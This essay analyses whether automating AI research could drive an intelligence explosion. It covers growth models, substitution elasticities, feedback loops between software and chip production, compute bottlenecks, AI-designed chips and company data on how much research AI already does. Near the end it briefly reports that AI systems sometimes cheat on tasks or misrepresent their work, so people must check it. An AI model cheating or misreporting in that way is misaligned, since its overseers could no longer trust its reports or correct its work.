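For progress to keep speeding up, the human share of the research has to keep falling, but it doesn't have to reach zero. If people permanently do a tenth of the work, progress can become at most ten times as fast. But if their share halves every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, and machines do the rest instantly, the speed-up doubles every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 times.

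Amdahl's law is easy to misapply because it uses a task's share of the time a project takes, which can differ a lot from its share of the hours people work. If a programmer and a theorist work side by side for a month and an AI takes over the programming, the project still takes a month because the theorist's work does. The law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, when in practice they would do more of the tasks that AI had sped up.

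### How far one kind of work can replace another

Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can make up for less of one input by using more of another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. It is zero for a fixed recipe, such as four wheels to a car, and infinite if one input can always replace the other at the same rate. The important boundary is 1, because below it output stays limited even with an unlimited supply of one input.

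Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, illustrate the infinite case by adding the work of machines to the work of people. Extra machine labour then always helps, and people never limit progress. Solomonoff and Moravec made the same assumption, so progress in their equations accelerates smoothly while people are still at work.

The other approach is to divide the work into tasks. A machine can fully replace a person in any task it has learned, but the tasks depend on one another, so a surplus of code only partly makes up for a shortage of good ideas about what to code. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

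Tadepalli also derives the largest factor by which research output can rise if machine work is free and people move to the tasks that machines cannot do. This factor is (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ)), where f is now the share of tasks that machines can do and σ is the elasticity. When σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law.

| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0 (Amdahl) | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.61 |
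|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35× | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 90% | 10× | 27× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 720× | 134,000× |

Even a limited ability to replace thinking with experiments makes a big difference. A scientist with free experiments can test a hundred ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Progress would rise by less than research output, because researchers duplicate work and ideas become harder to find. Still, the gap between 27-fold and 370-fold is large, and neither elasticity comes from measurements of how AI researchers work. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on studies of labour and capital in the wider economy, and Tadepalli takes 0.61 from the *GATE* model.

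### The weak-links argument

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" when output depends on the scarcest of them. In a separate paper, Charles Jones, who also worked with Bloom on the study of chip research, gives the example that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that economic growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

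The best evidence for an elasticity below 1 is the share of income that goes to computers. In the American private business sector, that share has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0%, even though the amount of computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, their share should have grown as they became cheaper.

That is good evidence about ordinary computers, but weaker evidence about AI that keeps learning new tasks. Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis suggests that new tasks matter most. They calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with the same improvements in machines. This figure is fragile because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. If businesses automated tasks at half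 the estimated rate, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Automation raises output more if people move to the tasks that machines can't do. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and can never do the other 5%. At an elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold gain in output if the amount of work on the remaining tasks stays the same. If people had been spread evenly across all the tasks and everyone moved to the remaining 5%, each of those tasks would have twenty times as many workers and the gain would be about 72-fold. Trammell and Korinek show that with plentiful machines, moving people in this way can make output grow exponentially for as long as engineers automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year.

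Moving people to the remaining work would be harder in AI research than in the equation, because not every good programmer is good at choosing experiments, and a laboratory may not need twenty times as many people to choose them. The gain also can't exceed 72-fold. If people keep doing the last 5% forever, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

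Even so, growth in their simulations speeds up for decades while people are still working. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, economic growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If the economy instead follows its broader historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Both simulations cover the whole economy, including nursing and construction, so AI research could move much faster than either.

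### An explosion in which people never quite leave

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks quickly enough. In one of their simulations, software research is fully automated but machines do only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model still reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

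Tadepalli goes further and assumes that AI research itself never becomes fully automated. As AI improves, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking towards zero. Progress can still accelerate without end, even with fixed numbers of people and chips, if AI improves fast enough in two ways:

- **Capability:** AI learns new tasks, so the human share shrinks and people hold up the rest less.
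- **Efficiency:** AI does more work per chip on the tasks it already knows, so the same hardware supplies more researchers.

Gains in AI efficiency and gains in AI capability cannot replace each other. Efficiency alone produces a huge surplus of work on the automated tasks, because the other tasks still depend on people. If AI only becomes more capable, the same chips are spread over more tasks without adding any workers. Removing people from research would therefore not sustain an acceleration if each AI researcher remained as expensive to run.

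For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli estimates a return that has to exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations, and the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80%. If this is right, the human part of research is probably not what would prevent an explosion.

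The capability estimate requires a bold extrapolation, because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli also attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software.

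This assumes that long tasks are the hard ones and that the 60% never falls. But deciding to abandon a line of research may take an experienced scientist only an hour and still be beyond an AI that can write software for a week. If such decisions always make up 5% of the tasks, Tadepalli's condition eventually fails. Before it does, research output could rise up to 72-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, or about 2,200-fold at 0.61. In these models, a permanent human share would rule out a mathematical singularity but still allow an enormous acceleration.

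### AI labour growing beside human labour

Carl Shulman has long placed the start of an intelligence explosion at a point where people still do much of the work. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that the start depends on how much AIs help. A fax machine that makes office workers 0.1% more productive will not set off explosive growth. Shulman would look for the time when AI contributes about as much to AI research as people do, raising their productivity by 50% or 100%.

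A 100% boost would cut the doubling time for software from, say, eight months to four. Better AI might then raise the boost to 200%, making research three times as fast as with people alone. The third doubling would take about 2.7 months if ideas had become no harder to find. Shulman points out that AI doesn't have to match people at everything for this to happen. Companies can run weak AIs thousands of times to equal one worker, take a majority vote among their answers, or have them write a billion programming exercises to train the next model.

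Patel objected that a researcher's job takes a whole portfolio of skills, including choosing an idea, finding the right approach and perhaps managing other people. By the limits above, even if machines' work were free, they would have to do at least 50% of the tasks to double research output at an elasticity of zero, 38% at 0.3 and 24% at 0.61. So AI would need a good part of the portfolio, but not all of it, to reach Shulman's milestone.

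Shulman thinks an AI with no human weaknesses would arrive "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". In 2023, when he spoke, factories already made tens of millions of advanced chips a year. If each of those chips did the work of forty researchers, the research workforce would jump from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Anyone who waited for full human-level ability before declaring an explosion would therefore miss most of it. Shulman adds that if research needs other inputs that AI cannot supply, these eventually become bottlenecks.

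### Research steps that cannot happen at the same time

Time could be such a bottleneck. The usual growth models set no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If each doubling of their number makes progress 1.6 times as fast, a million times as many researchers would make it about 12,000 times as fast, and adding more would speed it up further.

The economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the standard model, meaning tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results.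 One example is a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once.

Effective research effort then equals the workforce or the amount of work that these tools can handle at once, whichever is smaller. If a laboratory runs 20 million AI researchers but can only coordinate 100,000, it has the effective effort of 100,000, and more chips won't help until the tools improve. What happens after full automation depends on how fast they do:

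- If the tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard forecasts still hold.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise for ever.

So an r above 1 is still necessary for a software explosion on fixed hardware, but no longer sufficient.

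Two things limit how much parallel work can speed up AI research. First, experiments contain steps that depend on earlier steps, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any one of them finish sooner. Second, researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of the same AI may be bad at this because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

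Replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time gain, but both limits remain afterward. New AI researchers can start with everything their colleagues know, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records directly. After that gain, still only a limited number can usefully work together at any given time.

Trammell argues persuasively that adding researchers cannot speed up progress without limit, but gives no estimate of the limit. The maximum might be ten times today's pace or ten thousand times. In a calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a decade of rapid growth in AI research effort produces more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress. The calculation uses the standard assumption about adding researchers, which sets no such limit, so a low limit would cut the figure sharply.

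Researchers can also find ways around a slow step. Training runs can take three months or more, but Chan and colleagues note that a company could keep improving one model after its main training instead of starting again. More intelligent AIs might need fewer experiments. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to find out when extra agents stop helping.

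### Whether the last step out brings a jump

Tyler expects no jump in the pace of progress when people stop taking part in the research, because their reviews will already have become rare. Whether he is right depends on how long people take compared with the machines. Suppose a project once took people 100 days, and they now do one day of that work while machines do the rest.

| Speed of the machines | Days with people doing 1% | Days without people | Gain when people leave |
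|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 10.9 | 10 | 9% faster |
| 100× | 2.0 | 1 | twice as fast |
| 1,000× | 1.1 | 0.1 | 11 times as fast |

People do 1% of the original work in every row, but automating that 1% speeds up research only slightly in the first row and greatly in the last. With machines a thousand times as fast, people would have to do their part in about a quarter of an hour instead of a day for the gain from automating it to stay near 10%.

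Tyler's claim therefore holds if reviews become rarer and shorter as fast as the machines speed up, or if the machines can keep working during a review. A company in a close race would have strong reasons to arrange its research that way. The claim fails if every cycle must wait for people, for example because a law requires a person to approve each new model or only people can choose the next experiment. In that case, the faster the machines are, the more progress will speed up when people stop taking part in the research.

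The last human tasks can matter a great deal even without a jump. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation has two versions. In the first, machines eventually do every task, and in the second, people keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth is almost identical for about 75 years, then explodes in the first version and eventually falls to 0.5% a year in the second.

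## Whether chips or software could drive an explosion

In Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations, research speeds up because computers become cheaper and faster. Chan and colleagues keep the hardware fixed and let the software improve. Chips could therefore drive an explosion or play no part in starting one. They could also hold it back if AI researchers need more chips for their experiments than factories can supply.

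### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note for Forethought, distinguish three ways in which AI can improve AI:

- **Software:** AI finds better training methods, produces training data and improves the way finished models use computing time. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones.
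- **Chip technology:** AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes lithography machines. Each dollar spent on chips then buys more computing.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

For each loop, they estimate r and the odds that r is high enough to keep progress accelerating once AI does all the work.

| Loop | Estimated r | Odds by itself | Odds combined with the loops above |
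|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1, perhaps slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

These odds are very rough. They also leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower.

The estimate for chip technology starts from the historical r of about 5. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, and AI multiplies only that part, r falls to 3. The note then doubles r to 6, because more computing power lets a company train more capable AIs as well as run more copies. It reduces r to about 4 because researchers find the easiest ideas first, and lowers it again because experts think today's chip technology is approaching physical limits.

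The margin for error is smaller than a value of 4 suggests. If better tools produced much of the past progress, the historical r could be about 2 instead of 5, and 60% of that is 1.2. The case for acceleration would then depend heavily on the doubling step, which is based on Davidson's own estimate of how much larger training runs help.

The argument is simplest for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but so far innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The argument requires robots that can build and equip an entire chip factory, and nobody has made such robots yet.

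The note combines loops by adding their values of r. Research capacity depends on software quality multiplied by chip quality, so doubling either one doubles capacity. If doubling research effort brings 0.6 doublings of software quality and 0.7 doublings of chip quality, neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but together they produce 1.3 doublings of research capacity, which is enough to sustain it.

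The note gives 75% odds for the software and chip technology loops together, which is lower than one might expect from their separate odds. If the two loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough by itself would already be about 83%. The note makes the good point that the loops could fail for the same reason, which justifies some caution. For example, if extra intelligence helps little with research, all three loops are weak.

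### How long each loop takes

A feedback loop can accelerate and still be slow if each generation takes a long time. Ord gives examples of how much generation time varies between kinds of AI improvement. The figure for a chip factory is a general industry figure.

| What AI improves | Time for one pass |
|---|---|
| The program around a model, which gives it tools and instructions | seconds |
| The main training of the next model | months |
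| The supply of chips, by building a new factory | years |
| The lithography method, by replacing extreme ultraviolet light | decades |

Forethought's odds are therefore highest for chip production, where each pass takes years, and lowest for software, where it takes months or less. Suppose chip production doubles in three years and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Production would accelerate but still take about ten years to grow 16-fold. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of AI chips sold has recently been growing 16-fold every three years, mostly because buyers spend more.

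The shortest loops, in which an AI keeps redesigning the program around its model, probably don't lead to large gains. Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly because the model itself stays the same. Training a new model changes much more. If each training run took three months, a company could train twelve models in succession in the three years it takes to build one chip factory.

If software alone can produce an explosion, most of the explosion could therefore happen before the first factory that AI helped to plan opens. Hardware would still grow during that time, because companies have already ordered chips and started building factories. But it would grow only at the old pace, and AI researchers would be limited to the hardware this growth provided.

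### Research fields that help one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combine such loops in one growth model, which they call an innovation network. Progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Progress also makes the economy richer, which pays for more research, so research spending depends on earlier progress, unlike in Kurzweil's model. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

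A simplified example with only two fields, and no economic feedback, helps explain why a little automation outside software can matter. Let research capacity again be software quality times chip quality. In each field, let f be the percentage by which research effort rises when this capacity rises by 1%. It is 1 if AI does all the research, and in the simplest case it equals the share of the tasks that AI does. Each doubling of capacity then brings r times f doublings of that field's technology, so growth accelerates if

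r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ > 1

where 1 stands for software and 2 for chips. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's records put r for software at 0.96. With software research fully automated and no AI in chip research, the sum is 0.96 and progress slowly loses pace. If AI also does 5% of chip research and r for chips is 5, the sum rises to 1.21 and progress accelerates. Even with an r of 2 for chips, it is 1.06.

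Davidson, Halperin and colleagues fitted this simulation to recent trends in AI progress. It uses the same 5% figure outside software and reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

The effect of automating 5% of tasks depends on how easily AI's work can replace the work people still do. In the two-field example, more AI labour always means more chip research, even though people still do 95% of the tasks. If the tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up from automating 5% of them to a factor of 1.05. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues answer that AI could take over further tasks fast enough. This is reasonable, but the 5% is then only a starting point, and the forecast depends on how quickly automation spreads through chip research and the rest of the economy.

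The six years are also hard to reconcile with the time it takes to build factories. If each factory takes three years, only two can be built in sequence, and by Ord's theorem a singularity requires infinitely many passes through the loop. The software loop might complete more passes than the chip loops, but training runs take time too. The simulation is better evidence that moderate feedbacks can add up to a strong one than of what will happen in six years.

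### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute

AI researchers test ideas by training models. If companies suddenly had a million more researchers but no more chips, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. Or they might choose experiments so well that they needed far fewer of them.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses AI companies' spending to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The data consisted of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. When pay rose by 1% relative to the price of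 compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. That is an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above the boundary of 1, so by this estimate a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with experiments instead of raw compute, counting how many research training runs a company could afford at close to the size of its leading model. Leading models had grown so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that people could not replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional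 experiments.

| Data used | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The choice matters greatly for a software explosion. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that r is above 1. With an elasticity below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, if compute and researchers start out equally important, even an unlimited number of researchers would only double the effort. Progress could then accelerate forever only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. But in that case human researchers would have been enough to start an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

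Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is less robust than they suggest. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but with the different compute prices the estimate falls to 0.89, on the other side of the boundary.

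The main disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run that uses a thousandth of the leading model's compute is informative enough, a company can do a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to learn from small runs doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but an improving one could. If AI researchers learned to draw the same conclusions from runs ten times smaller, they could do ten times as many experiments on the same chips.

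### How much algorithmic progress depended on scale

Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements had saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. Even when they included published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

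Much of the missing gain turned up when they varied the size of the models. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer, but to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. The advantage of the transformer therefore grows with scale. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives these figures:

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency |
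|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. Ho and colleagues' estimate is still 6.5 times as large as this total. The total is also a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so a small error in the trend would change it considerably. The study stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length, which by another estimate helps about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

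If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, some of what researchers have counted as algorithmic progress came from buying more chips. They give the example of a company that trains one fixed transformer design with more compute every year. The design's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. This is a further reason to suspect that estimates of r from a period of rapid hardware growth are too high.

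It also partly supports the idea that hardware drove all the progress, since the transformer would have been a fairly modest improvement without far more compute. But hardware alone was not enough, because companies would have needed 352 times as much compute to get the same results in 2023 without the transformer. Moore's law, even in the loose sense, also doesn't explain most of the growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute behind notable models, which is about two doublings a year. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, that accounts for only half a doubling a year, or about a quarter of the growth.

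The result is less discouraging for an explosion on fixed hardware than it first seems. Models would no longer grow, so old inventions would stop becoming more valuable. But a new invention that works best at large scale would bring its full benefit immediately, since the leading companies already train at that scale. Finding it would be harder, because a method that looks useless in a small test might be excellent in a large one, and researchers could overlook it unless they had the chips for large experiments. This makes Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate somewhat more believable, at least for the rare inventions that matter most.

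### How AI already improves chips

The loops between AI and hardware already exist on a small scale. AlphaChip, an AI system from Google DeepMind, arranges the blocks of circuitry on a chip one at a time, as if playing a board game. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip has done more of the layout in every new generation of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that it placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with 3.2% less wire than human experts, and 25 blocks of the next generation, Trillium, with 6.2% less. Some chip-design researchers dispute the original AlphaChip study. A comment in isof4ult's forum thread *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* lists critical papers by a Google researcher, a university group in San Diego and the chip designer Igor Markov.

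AlphaEvolve is more general. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports gains that include a simpler arithmetic circuit for a future TPU and a faster way to multiply matrices when training Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini is one of the models AlphaEvolve uses, so the system helped speed up the training of a model it relies on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in TPU design. In two days, it found better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

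OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had redesigned circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first chip for running AI models, and in future processors from the chip maker AMD.

| What AI improved | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of work in Google's data centres | 0.7% of all computing capacity recovered | Google DeepMind |
| One matrix routine in the training of Gemini | routine 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | Google DeepMind |
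| Jalapeño's vector unit | about 13% less circuit area | OpenAI |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | about 10% less circuit area | OpenAI |
| Blocks of an AMD graphics processor | up to 14% better in power, performance and area | OpenAI |

Most of these gains are small next to the growth of the industry. If Google's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power do, a 0.7% gain would equal less than three days' growth. Halving Gemini's training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%. The gains in circuit design are larger, and tests of the finished chip confirmed those for Jalapeño. But Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that they apply to individual blocks. A 14% improvement in one block therefore does not make the whole processor 14% faster.

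OpenAI describes the AMD result as roughly a year of progress in under five months, which would make this part of the work at least 2.4 times as fast. AMD has already sent the factory a design that includes some of the changes. It is unclear how long this pace could last. A circuit that does a fixed job cannot shrink for ever, so further gains would eventually have to come from new architectures or manufacturing methods.

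### A chip designed in two weeks

The start-up Architect Labs has gone furthest in automating the design of a whole chip. According to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), two human architects wrote the specification for an AI chip called Redwood, and the company's AI system then produced and checked the entire design in less than two weeks. The system also wrote the software that runs on the chip. When the architects change the specification, the system can produce and check most of a new design within 48 hours. An AI model running on Redwood has suggested improvements to the chip's timing and software.

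So far Redwood runs only on a programmable chip that engineers use to test designs. The company projects that a manufactured version would deliver 3.4 times as much performance per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. *EdgeALM* (2026), a paper on a competing design, objects that the evaluation covered only a text model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes another system, Design Conductor 2.0, which designed a chip for running language models, starting from a research paper on a method called TurboQuant. The survey finds that researchers have rarely tested such methods on AI chips, and hardly at all on the memory systems of the hardware that trains and runs large models.

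Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that human engineers still define the architecture and make the fundamental decisions about what a chip does. Redwood fits this description because people wrote its specification. But Redwood is still a large step beyond the tools of the early 2020s, which optimised designs that engineers had already made and left them to decide what to try next.

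Faster design would speed up hardware progress a lot at first, but the time needed for manufacturing and testing would then limit further gains. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design and 6 months to manufacture and test. If AI cut the design time to two weeks, each generation would take 6.5 months instead of 30, making it 4.6 times as fast. Eliminating the last two weeks of design would make little difference. Because these generations would all use the same manufacturing process, each would probably bring a smaller gain than the last.

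AI has begun to help with manufacturing methods too. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times as fast, so it can simulate larger pieces of a chip. Better simulations could replace some of the physical experiments that Jed Harris thought faster computers would not speed up, but Substrate's engineers would still have to build and test the machines.

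### Limits on chips, factories and money

Every hardware loop must eventually slow down. Forethought's note describes acceleration as the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as a technology nears its physical limits. Ord adds that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, so progress could continue with some other technology. But a new technology needs new materials, machines and factories, which belong to the slowest loops. The supply of chips could also stop growing long before chips reached their physical limits. Gundlach and colleagues mention energy, the semiconductor supply chain and regulation as possible limits, and expect any of them to slow progress in algorithms as well.

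Money will limit the present growth fairly soon. Epoch AI's figures imply that buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips in late 2025, and that this spending was growing about 1.7-fold a year. World output is now roughly $115 trillion a year. If spending on AI chips kept growing at that rate, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in seven or eight years and all of it in about twelve.

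Once spending stops growing, the supply of computing power can rise only as fast as chips improve, doubling every 1.7 years at the current rate instead of every nine months. AI could postpone that point if it made the economy grow much faster, as it does in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model. But that growth would have to come first, because chip makers need the money years before a new factory produces anything.

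## What AI companies' records show about pace and human involvement

Applying the rival definitions of an intelligence explosion requires measuring how much of the research AI does and how fast AI improves. In 2026 AI companies began to publish internal figures on both, and Anthropic published far more than its competitors. In November METR reported on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's private data. AI's share of the research and its rate of improvement both rose steeply during the year.

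### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed record is *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. In it, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

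The amount of code written is a poor measure of research. Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa's July note for METR (2026) lists possible reasons. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. Some researchers may just enjoy having an AI write programs. They may also use it for low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, which Kwa thinks may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have paid someone to spend four years on them.

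A better measure is the share of research and development that Claude completes with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues give Anthropic's figures as 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. So in the spring, Claude was writing most of the code but finishing almost none of the research by itself. Anthropic based these estimates on its own models' ratings, and it isn't obvious how much guidance counts as "high-level", so the direction is more reliable than the exact figures.

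*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. A few months of data are weak evidence for that forecast. A share that has grown 26-fold in five months cannot do so again, and researchers presumably handed over the easiest work first.

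The other companies' statements are harder to compare. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI and Google as saying that their staff use AI in practically all technical work, which could be true whether AI did 5% of that work or 50%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for in-house coding had grown 100-fold in six months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028.

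### What people still do

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same small training program and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how much room for improvement the original program left, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

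In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

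Anthropic tested judgement more directly with records of research sessions. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

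The 64% win rate comes from moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these scores would beat the human about 42% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence that Claude's judgement is getting better, but the 64% doesn't mean it is already better than the researchers'.

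Debugging is another weakness. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to check their work. Checking has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than engineers can review it. Claude now reviews proposed changes as well, and when Anthropic tried this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

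Anthropic doubts that the missing judgement will slow progress much. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, people could keep choosing the direction for years while progress became much faster.

### What staff report about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was four times as much. By October, staff in informal Slack polls estimated the gain from the best internal model at around 12 times. According to The Indian Express, this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

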